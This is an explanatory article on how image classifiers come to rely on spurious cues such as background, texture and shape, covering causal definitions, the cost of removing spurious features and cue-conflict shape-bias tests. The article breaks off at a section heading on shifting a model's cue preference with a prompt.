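# Which image cues cause a classifier's label: separating shape, texture and background from mere correlation

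## What image classifiers can learn from a picture

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cow" or "wolf". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, whose rule for connecting pixels to labels is stored in millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than written by hand. A classifier can be very accurate and still depend on something other than the object, such as the grass under a cow. Researchers study which parts of a picture cause the classifier's label and whether the label should depend on them.

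### Training and the main kinds of network

Training needs a collection of pictures that people have already labelled. For each picture, the network gives every possible label a probability. A loss function turns the probability of the correct label into a penalty. The usual one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the penalty is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. This procedure doesn't specify which cues the network should use, such as an animal's outline or fur.

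Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image and stack the results in layers. Early layers respond to edges and blobs, and deeper ones to more complex patterns, as *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) summarises. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, and a mechanism called attention lets each patch take in information from all the others, however far apart. Vision-language models train on pictures paired with text. The best known, CLIP, learns to place a picture and its description close together in a shared numerical space. It can then classify a picture by finding the label whose text is nearest to it in that space. Larger models of this kind join an image network to a language model and answer questions in words.

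### Four cues in one photograph

A cue is a kind of information in an image that can help to predict its label. A photograph of a brown and white cow standing side-on in a meadow contains at least four cues.

In a photo of a brown and white cow in a field, shape is the arrangement of the cow's contours. Global shape is the whole outline, with its long back and four legs, and local shape is the form of a part such as a horn or an ear. Texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, here the short hair on the flank. Colour is the brown and white of the coat. The background is everything outside the cow, such as the grass, a fence or the sky.

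These distinctions are less clear in practice. Islam and colleagues define shape as the silhouette alone, but the earlier work they build on also counted contours inside the outline, such as the line of a jaw. A network could therefore encode little about silhouettes but plenty about shape in the wider sense.

### Why training rewards the grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network has to tell cows from camels, when most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. In an invented set of 500 photographs of each animal, 475 of the cows are on grass and 475 of the camels are on sand. A rule based only on the ground labels 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. A network that assigns 50% to each animal has a loss of 1 bit per picture, while one that uses only the ground and assigns 95%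 to its answer has an average loss of about 0.29 bits. Gradient descent follows that reduction, regardless of whether grass makes an animal a cow.

Grass is a spurious cue here because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution by using a spurious cue. In a dim photograph where the outline is hard to make out, grass carries information about the label, so the best possible predictor for the training data would use it. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut without any failure of optimisation.

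The standard test doesn't detect any of this. Developers shuffle their labelled pictures, hold some back as a test set and measure accuracy on those. Because of the shuffling, the test set comes from the same distribution as the training set, so about 95% of its cows also stand on grass, and classifying by the ground alone scores about 95% again. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. That difference would show that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but shuffling the two sets together hides it.

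*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three cues: outline, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. A test set with the same layout cannot show which cue it used. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned position. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every pixel. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its filters respond in the same way wherever a shape lies.

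Testing classifiers in new settings also exposes shortcuts in real applications. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's rate of the disease.

The evidence for the cow example is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a commercial recognition service's output for three photographs of cows. The service labelled the cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For one beach photograph, none of the top five labels named an animal, and for the other, the closest label was "mammal". They did not train a cow classifier. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits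 them with training a network to distinguish cows from camels, but it seems to merge their photographs with the cow-and-camel thought experiment.

Beery and colleagues measured error on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Their CNN mislabeled 19.06% of pictures taken on new days at locations it had seen in training, and 41.04% of pictures taken at new locations. The locations differ in lighting and camera type as well as background. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones.

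*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports a larger fall in accuracy. CLIP with a small add-on trained on African camera-trap pictures reached 84.77% accuracy on African pictures but only 16.17% on American ones. The species differ between the continents as well as the scenery, so this gap also can't be attributed to background alone. Later experiments that swap backgrounds while keeping the object come much closer to isolating the effect of background.

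Larger and more varied training datasets have not solved the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that large vision-language models are no longer trained to predict the labels of a single task, which makes it harder to predict which associations they will learn. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) lists zebras with grassland and sharks with water among the known associations. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such models may still rely on the background when the object is absent.

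### Why the easy cue tends to win

A network can learn to use only one of two cues, even when both predict the label equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough for perfect accuracy. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the result. Larger networks and ensembles behaved the same way.

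This tendency is usually called simplicity bias. It is strong, but design choices can shift it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments on similar collages in which researchers tuned the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit of the network, to favour one half of the collage or the other. This moved networks towards relying on the photograph, but they still classified it less accurately than a network trained on unambiguous data.

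*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In artificial data, one cue had a predictivity of 90% and another 85%, but the less predictive cue's signal was 64 times as large. Networks relied on that cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce such a bias, and extra depth increased it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a common CNN also favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive of the label. This is directly relevant to the cow example, since a meadow often fills more of the frame than the animal does.

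Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of data. They treat a trained network as if it had picked the rule with the smallest total description:

total cost = L + N × D

The total number of bits for a rule is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training pictures, and D is the number of extra bits the rule uses per picture compared with knowing the true probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grass rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and a shape rule has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. The grass rule has the smaller total below 2,500 pictures, and the shape rule has the smaller total above that. In Marty and colleagues' tests on coloured handwritten digits, the dataset sizes at which this formula predicts a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which real networks switched.

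More data does not always help, though. In another version of the task, each picture carried a small watermark that revealed its source, which improved prediction only for networks that had memorised many watermark patterns. The networks used the digit's shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with more data they switched to the watermark, which is useless on pictures from a new source.

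*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that within one training run, networks first learn differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more complex statistics. The paper allows that the bias may actually be toward patterns that occur disproportionately often, which in nature happen to be simple. Islam and colleagues found that a CNN acquires most of its shape information in the first few passes through the training pictures, so learning simple statistics first does not imply learning texture early and shape late. However, a network can contain shape information without that information determining the label.

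### The wolf and the husky

The most repeated example of a shortcut is a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made that classifier bad on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple statistical model on features from an existing CNN. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

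Researchers tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At that point, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible feature. The researchers then showed the same pictures with the regions behind each prediction marked. After that, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 named the snow.

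Retellings often omit that the shortcut was deliberate. Islam and colleagues, for example, present it as the way a well-known CNN tells the two animals apart. The experiment doesn't show how often shortcuts arise in ordinary training. It does suggest that trained people can miss an obvious shortcut when they see only the pictures and the classifier's answers, although the sample was small and there was no comparison group that looked a second time without seeing explanations.

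### Interventions, confounders and counterfactuals

Saying that snow or grass *causes* a classifier's answer usually means that intervening on it would change the answer. An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value while leaving the mechanisms of the others alone. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes that look alike in passive measurements because they correlate equally well with some trait. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait, but knocking out gene B has no effect on it, because a common cause drives both gene B and the trait.

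Grass resembles gene B. Farm country puts both cows and grass in front of the camera, and a common cause of this sort is a confounder. A structural causal model expresses the situation as a set of equations, each of which produces one variable from its causes and from noise:

```
place        := noise
animal       := f(place, noise)
background   := f(place, noise)
photograph   := f(animal, background, noise)
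true label   := f(animal)
model output := f(photograph)
```

Each f is a different function. The intervention do replaces only the third line. The animal and the true label stay the same, but the output may change because the background affects it through the photograph. By contrast, selecting beach pictures from an existing collection also changes the mix of labels, because those pictures come from the coast, where cows are rare.

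A counterfactual question concerns one particular case, such as whether the classifier would still have answered "cow" if *this* cow had stood on sand. To answer it, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen infer the noise from the photograph (this pose, this light), replace the equation for the background, and run the model again. The result is a counterfactual image, which shows how the picture would have looked if one factor had differed and everything it doesn't affect had stayed the same. Strictly, the image should also lose any green tint that the meadow cast on the cow's belly, which a crude cut-and-paste would keep. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, build such images by treating shape, texture and background as separate mechanisms. Their example is a purple cow on the moon, which a classifier should still label "cow".

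### The model's output and the true label

The equations contain two different effects, the model's output and the true label, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Anyone who can run a classifier can determine what causes its output by changing a picture and running it again. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) treats explaining an output as stating how it would have differed under various interventions. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) argues that choosing the input is already an intervention and requires no causal knowledge of the world. By the same argument, the causal structure that such tests uncover belongs to the model and need not match anything outside it.

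The causes of an image's true label involve animals, diseases and the people who assign labels. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that causation presumably runs between the real things the camera recorded, not between pixels. Identifying the causes of the label therefore requires assumptions about how the pictures and labels came about, or data from several settings and assumptions about what stays fixed between them. Editing a thousand photographs can show that a classifier's output depends on the grass in the background, but people know the grass should not count because they know that a cow led onto a beach is still a cow.

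## Deciding which cues ought to determine the label

Whether a cue such as grass is spurious depends on the task, so someone who knows the task has to decide. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cows and camels by the ground under the animal would be poor at classifying species, but the same weights and outputs would work well for classifying the type of ground.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

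In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a common cause, rather than from one variable affecting the other. Machine learning papers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, a correlation was called spurious because it fails on new data; in 104, because it is irrelevant to the task; in 80, because it does harm; and in 53, because a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

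The reasons can conflict. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tide and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable enough to predict one from the other. Most nurses are women, and a model that learned this would often be right on new data, but a developer may still reject the correlation as a stereotype. Working on new data is also an incomplete test, because no rule works on every possible collection of pictures. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the developer intends.

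Formal definitions don't remove that dependence. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with a class but does not predict it, which fits badly with grass that predicts "cow" 95% of the time. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog pictures, calls a correlated, non-causal feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. Grass would then be spurious for one network and not for another, which confuses what a model does with what it should do. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) requires that the feature have no meaningful connection to the process that generates the task's data. For example, a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. The paper leaves the decision to domain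 experts, which seems right, but "meaningful connection" gives them little guidance.

### Bars that predict and bars that cause

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives a more precise definition, in which the target is a behaviour that an image can influence, such as a person's answer or a neuron's firing.

In their example, two hidden coins determine the image. If the first lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The target is a yes-or-no response. A horizontal bar makes "yes" more likely, and so does heads on the first coin, independently of the image. The vertical bar has no effect on the response, but it is correlated with "yes" because heads on the first coin produces the bar and also makes "yes" more likely.

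Suppose the chance of "yes" is 10% when the first coin lands tails and the image has no horizontal bar, 50% when the coin lands heads or the image has a horizontal bar but not both, and 90% when both are true. The middle column below covers images as they occur, and the last column covers images that an experimenter has drawn. Drawing an image doesn't change the coins.

| Bars in the image | "Yes" when observed | "Yes" when drawn |
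|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Vertical only | 50% | 30% |
| Horizontal only | 50% | 70% |
| Both | 90% | 70% |

In observed images, the two bars predict the label equally well. The label is "yes" for 70% of images with a vertical bar and 30% of those without one, and the figures for the horizontal bar are the same. But drawing a horizontal bar on images raises the rate of "yes" from 30% to 70%, while drawing a vertical bar does not change it.

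Chalupka and colleagues base their definitions on these two columns. Here T is the target, I is the image, and man(I = i) is an intervention that sets the pixels to image i.

- Images i and j are in the same *observational class* if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).
- They are in the same *causal class* if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).
- The *visual cause* is the variable whose value tells which causal class an image belongs to. Here it is the presence of a horizontal bar.
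- The *spurious correlate* is the variable that tells apart the observational classes inside one causal class. Here it is the presence of a vertical bar.

Testing every image to find the causal classes is infeasible, since there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The Causal Coarsening Theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. It applies to a yes-or-no target that comes after the image and does not appear in it, with finitely many possible images and hidden states, and it assumes that manipulating the image leaves the hidden variables unchanged. Under these conditions, for almost all probability distributions that produce a given set of observational classes, every causal class consists of whole observational classes. Images that give the same probability for the target therefore also have the same effect on it, so one experiment per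 observational class is enough.

"Almost all" excludes exact numerical coincidences, and the table above contains one. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar have the same observational rate, 50%, so they form a single observational class, but drawing them gives rates of 30% and 70%. In this set-up, that happens whenever the two bars correlate exactly equally with the target. If the rate for vertical-only images were 51%, there would be four observational classes, and four experiments would reveal the two causal classes. But a researcher would need about 20,000 images of each kind to separate 50% from 51% by two standard errors. Near-coincidences therefore remain a practical problem, because the theorem does not account for sampling error.

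Part of the correlation between the visual cause and the target can be spurious. If every image is entirely black or white, and a hidden variable affects both the shade and the target, there is no second feature that could account for the spurious part. It also isn't always possible to change one feature alone, because features such as brightness and shape occupy the same pixels.

### Two accounts of where labels come from

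The theorem needs a target that responds to the image, and not every label does. Editing an animal's photograph can change an annotator's answer but not the animal's species. Chalupka and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they point out that moving a barometer's needle won't improve the weather, although a barometer reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, treat labels as causes of images. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the hand movement that produces the picture. Recovering the 7 from the picture means predicting a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. They assume that the way a label produces an image does not depend on how common the label is. Bayes' rule then gives

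P(label | image) = P(image | label) × P(label) / P(image)

so the right answer for the same image can shift with the class frequencies. Say that 80% of wolves and 20% of huskies have a grey coat (invented figures). If the two animals are equally common, a grey coat means "wolf" with probability 80%. If only one animal in ten is a wolf, that falls to 31%, although neither animal looks any different.

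On this account, a cow's kind produces its outline, its coat and, because cows live in particular places, much of the scenery around it. None of these features causes the correct label, since a horse painted with stripes is still a horse. So a "causal cue" can only mean one that the object's kind produces, and shape, texture and even habitat all qualify. They differ in how easily their link to the kind breaks. A cow keeps its coat wherever it goes, but it can easily be moved off the grass.

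In a dialogue at the end of the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, one of two students argues the opposite: most image classification is causal, because people look at pixels and produce labels, and the network imitates them. If several people label each image, their combined answer is nearly deterministic, so the rule from pixels to label should stay the same in new settings. Chalupka and colleagues similarly call standard vision datasets "already causal data". On this view, a cue is causal if changing it would change the annotators' answer. Shape and texture can both count, and so can grass, if the annotators relied on it in a photograph too dim to show the animal.

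The other student replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. Changing the X-ray would not alter the biopsy result, so the causal account fails in this case.

Some evidence favours the anticausal account, in which labels produce images. Unlabelled images should improve a classifier if this account is right, because they then carry information about the labels, but not if images produce labels. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks agreed with this prediction. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, reject both accounts and propose that hidden properties of the thing cause both its image and its label. Unlabelled images could help in that case too, so the benchmark results don't show whether this account or the anticausal one is right.

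*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) combines the two accounts in one diagram, where the true class produces the features and people use those features to assign the recorded label. This is probably the most useful version for practical work, because it shows how the recorded label can differ from the true class. If annotators call huskies wolves whenever they see snow, then snow causes the recorded label. A developer should treat that as a labelling error if the goal is to identify the species, but not if it is to predict what annotators will say.

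### Whether texture and context are legitimate evidence

Bell and Wang note that Ye and colleagues class texture, background and secondary objects as non-essential. They also quote the argument by Geirhos and colleagues that a rule based on texture alone fails to capture object recognition as people understand it. That argument appeals to human-likeness, so its strength depends on how accurate its account of human vision is. Bell and Wang point to findings that visual perception differs between societies, and to medical systems that developers explicitly want to outperform people.

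Other researchers treat texture the same way as shape. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) lists both among the factors from which a photographer produces the label. Some classes can be distinguished mostly by texture. Corduroy and denim, for example, differ in their weave, and the outline of a pair of trousers doesn't show which fabric it is. A general rule that labels may depend on shape but not texture would make a fabric classifier useless.

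Whether context should determine the label is harder to judge. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing every link between object and background as spurious. They cite research showing that people use the surroundings to identify objects in cluttered or ambiguous scenes. They also cite an experiment on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong.

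In their experiments, context hurt accuracy in one task and helped in another. They compared a network given whole pictures with one trained and tested on crops around the object. On the dog pictures of *Spawrious*, where each breed has its own type of background in training and the pairing changes in the test, cropping raised accuracy from 37.91% to 94.31%. On photographs of fungi, cropping lowered the average accuracy per species from 47.57% to 44.96%. Many fungi grow only in certain conditions, which are visible in the background. Part of the loss may instead come from the automatic cropping, which the researchers say was cruder on fungi.

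They then combined the two networks, using the crop's answer when it was more confident after a correction for how clearly the crop showed an object. This gave 48.17% on fungi but 82.95% on the dogs, more than 11 points below the crops alone. So even a cautious use of context reduces performance when the background is misleading.

### What removing a spurious cue can cost

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a cue everyone agrees is spurious can raise the error, even when the cue adds no information beyond the legitimate features.

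Their smallest example has two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂, a target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂, for a fixed number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

- Without s, the learner gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0.
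- With s, it spreads the weight and predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The true weight on z₂ is 2. The model's effective weight on z₂ is α with s and 0 without it, so removing s makes the model worse if α is closer to 2 than 0 is. With α = 1.5, the weight is off by 0.5 with s and by 2 without it. With α = −2, it is off by 4 with s, so removal helps. Because z₂ does not vary in the training data, using s amounts to guessing its weight, and the guess may be good or bad. With more legitimate features, the guess can be good for one and bad for another, so removing s can help some groups of people and hurt others that differ in those features.

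Khani and Liang found this pattern in photographs of celebrities. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person wore lipstick. One version also received a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. They "removed" this cue by withholding the input, so any earrings stayed visible in the photograph.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earring input | Accuracy without it |
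|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Although the overall loss was one point, one group gained almost 26 points and another lost almost 11. Removing a spurious cue can do harm even when the data are balanced so that the cue and the target are statistically independent. It can also increase reliance on another spurious cue. When the researchers removed an input for hair colour and kept the one for earrings, accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

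Unlabelled pictures recovered most of the overall loss. The network with the earring input labelled 50,000 more photographs, and a network without that input then learned from those labels as well. It reached 83.2% overall and kept 58.7% for people with earrings only. In a similar test on pairs of handwritten digits, the loss from removing a cue shrank as the labelled data grew, so a classifier trained on millions of pictures may lose less than these small networks did. Earrings are still not a legitimate sign of lipstick, but these findings mean that a developer should check the results for each group before and after removing a cue.

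### What to do with each cue

For every cue, experiments on the model can test whether it affects the label, but people who know the task need to judge whether it should, preferably before they see the model's results. If annotators define the label, a cue should matter if changing it would change a careful annotator's answer. If the label is a fact about the world, such as a species, the test is looser, and a cue should matter if being that kind of object produces it wherever the classifier is likely to be used on such objects.

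| | Cue determines the label | Cue does not determine the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses it** | Keep it, and check that it still works in poor light or when something hides part of the object. | Treat it as a shortcut. Measure accuracy where the link breaks, then retrain, and compare every group before and after. |
| **Model does not use it** | Check that the cue is visible at the model's resolution, then add training pictures in which easier cues fail. | Leave it alone, and test again after any change to the data or the model. |

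Habitat is hard to place in this table because birch woodland is evidence of a mushroom's species but does not define it. A developer might reasonably let a field guide app use the woodland as a cue, provided that its users photograph mushrooms where they grow. The same network would need retraining on images cropped to the mushroom before anyone used it to identify mushrooms in a kitchen.

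## Testing shape against texture with conflicting images

In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline almost always comes with cat fur, so a correct label doesn't show which one a classifier used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried removing texture by testing four well-known CNNs on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects. The networks recognised these much less often than people did. But they had been trained on photographs, and CNNs tend to perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture, so this did not show that they ignored shape. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

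### Building and scoring the test

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck. These supply the shapes.
2. Collect 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. Animals supply patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no surface pattern of its own, so its texture picture shows many bottles side by side.
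3. Replace any picture that one of the networks under test gets wrong. Otherwise a network could seem to reject a cue that it never recognised.
4. Merge pairs of pictures by style transfer. This algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new picture until an existing network's responses to it match two targets. Their spatial layout should resemble the responses to the object photograph, and their overall statistics, such as which filters tend to respond together, should resemble the responses to the texture picture.
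5. Make five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of them both cues come from the same category, so leave those out of the score and keep 1,200.
6. Run the network. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so translate its predictions into the 16 categories with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. "Tabby cat", for instance, counts as "cat".

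ResNet-50, a common CNN, gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for the cat with elephant skin, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

Ten people saw the same 1,280 images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process each image in a single forward pass. The researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. A cat with elephant skin indeed has no true species, so the test concerns only what causes an output, not what causes a true label.

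The score is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

and it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In a later test by Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, a vision-language model called InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the shape category for 732 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 340 and some other category for 128. Its shape bias is 732 / (732 + 340), or 68.3%.

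Because the score is a ratio, it does not show how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model picking the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one picking them in 80% and 20%. Reporting the shape and texture decisions as shares of all images alongside the ratio is safer.

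Small gaps between scores also mean little. With 1,072 independent decisions, a score of 68.3% would have a standard error of 1.4 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the same 160 shapes and 48 textures recur throughout the set. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared each model with its own image encoder, no difference of three points or less was statistically significant.

### The first scores

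These are the results that Geirhos and colleagues published for people and for the standard ImageNet networks of 2012 to 2015.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Deeper, wider and more compact CNNs also favoured texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. Many of the conflict images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, which the ratio does not show either.

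To check whether the instructions mattered, the researchers also asked ten new people to go by shape, and the results hardly changed. They asked another ten to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but these people still went by shape in about 70% of their shape-or-texture decisions. So the human preference for shape is partly involuntary, at least when people see a picture for a fifth of a second.

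Something in ordinary ImageNet training must encourage ResNet-50's preference for texture, because the same architecture reached a shape bias of 81% after training on pictures whose original textures had been replaced with the styles of random paintings.

### What produces the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained networks directly on conflicting images, labeled by either shape or texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters built from small copies of another letter, because both tasks have the same best possible error rate. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

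They then varied the training on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Developers usually train a network on a random crop of each picture, which can cover as little as 8% of its area and is enlarged to full size. A crop of a cat photo may contain plenty of fur and no outline. Using a central crop instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

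Randomly distorting the colours, blurring the picture or adding noise also helped, and the effects added up. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
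| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the higher score reflects a real gain in shape decisions, which more than tripled. But the score can rise mostly because a network becomes worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues also changed the training objective, for example by training a network to predict how far an image had been rotated and then fitting a classifier on the features it had learned. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%, but its shape decisions rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, while its texture decisions fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

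Another objective, SimCLR, trains a network without labels to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly. It gave a shape bias of 37.0%, while ordinary training with labels and the same alterations gave 40.4%. The alterations therefore seem to matter more than the objective.

Architecture also had a small effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over nearby positions lowered the score only from 23.2% to 20.2%, and three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Across the training objectives, AlexNet versions classified by shape more often than ResNet-50 versions. Objective and architecture both had statistically clear effects, but these were much smaller than the effect of altering the training images.

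Despite this preference, the networks still contain shape information. A simple classifier that read AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape was harder to identify from layers closer to the output, so these networks seem to discard some shape information just before the final label.

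### Transformers and larger models

Earlier research reviewed by Gavrikov and colleagues found that vision transformers tend to score higher than CNNs, and that training on images paired with text raises their score further. A widely used version of CLIP scores about 60%. These results seem to conflict with the small effect of attention in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, but their network used attention only over small neighbourhoods. CLIP also differs from a standard ResNet-50 in its data and objective, and the score alone can't show which of these differences is responsible.

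Model size also seemed to help. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match until then to the human balance of shape and texture. Imagen, an image generator adapted for classification, later reached a shape bias of 99%, slightly above that of people. One explanation was that a network learns about shape by learning to generate images.

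Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's shape bias. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They took an open version of CLIP with a shape bias of 60% and blurred the test pictures without retraining it. More blur raised its shape bias, by enough to account for Imagen's result.

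Blurring changed the ratio and also made the model's mistakes more like people's. Wolff and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 0 when a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when their mistakes coincide completely. Moderate blur raised it from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. They suggest that the blur resembles the filtering in human vision when a picture appears only briefly. A higher shape bias can therefore make a model behave more like a person in this experiment without the model learning anything new about shape.

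The training objective may still have some effect on shape bias. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied the balance between training a network to predict labels and training it to learn which images are likely. A mixture of the two produced the shape bias closest to that of humans.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a conflict set based on TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. As in the original experiments, standard image networks mostly followed texture, but networks whose training also used language relied on shape much more.

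### Shifting the preference with a prompt

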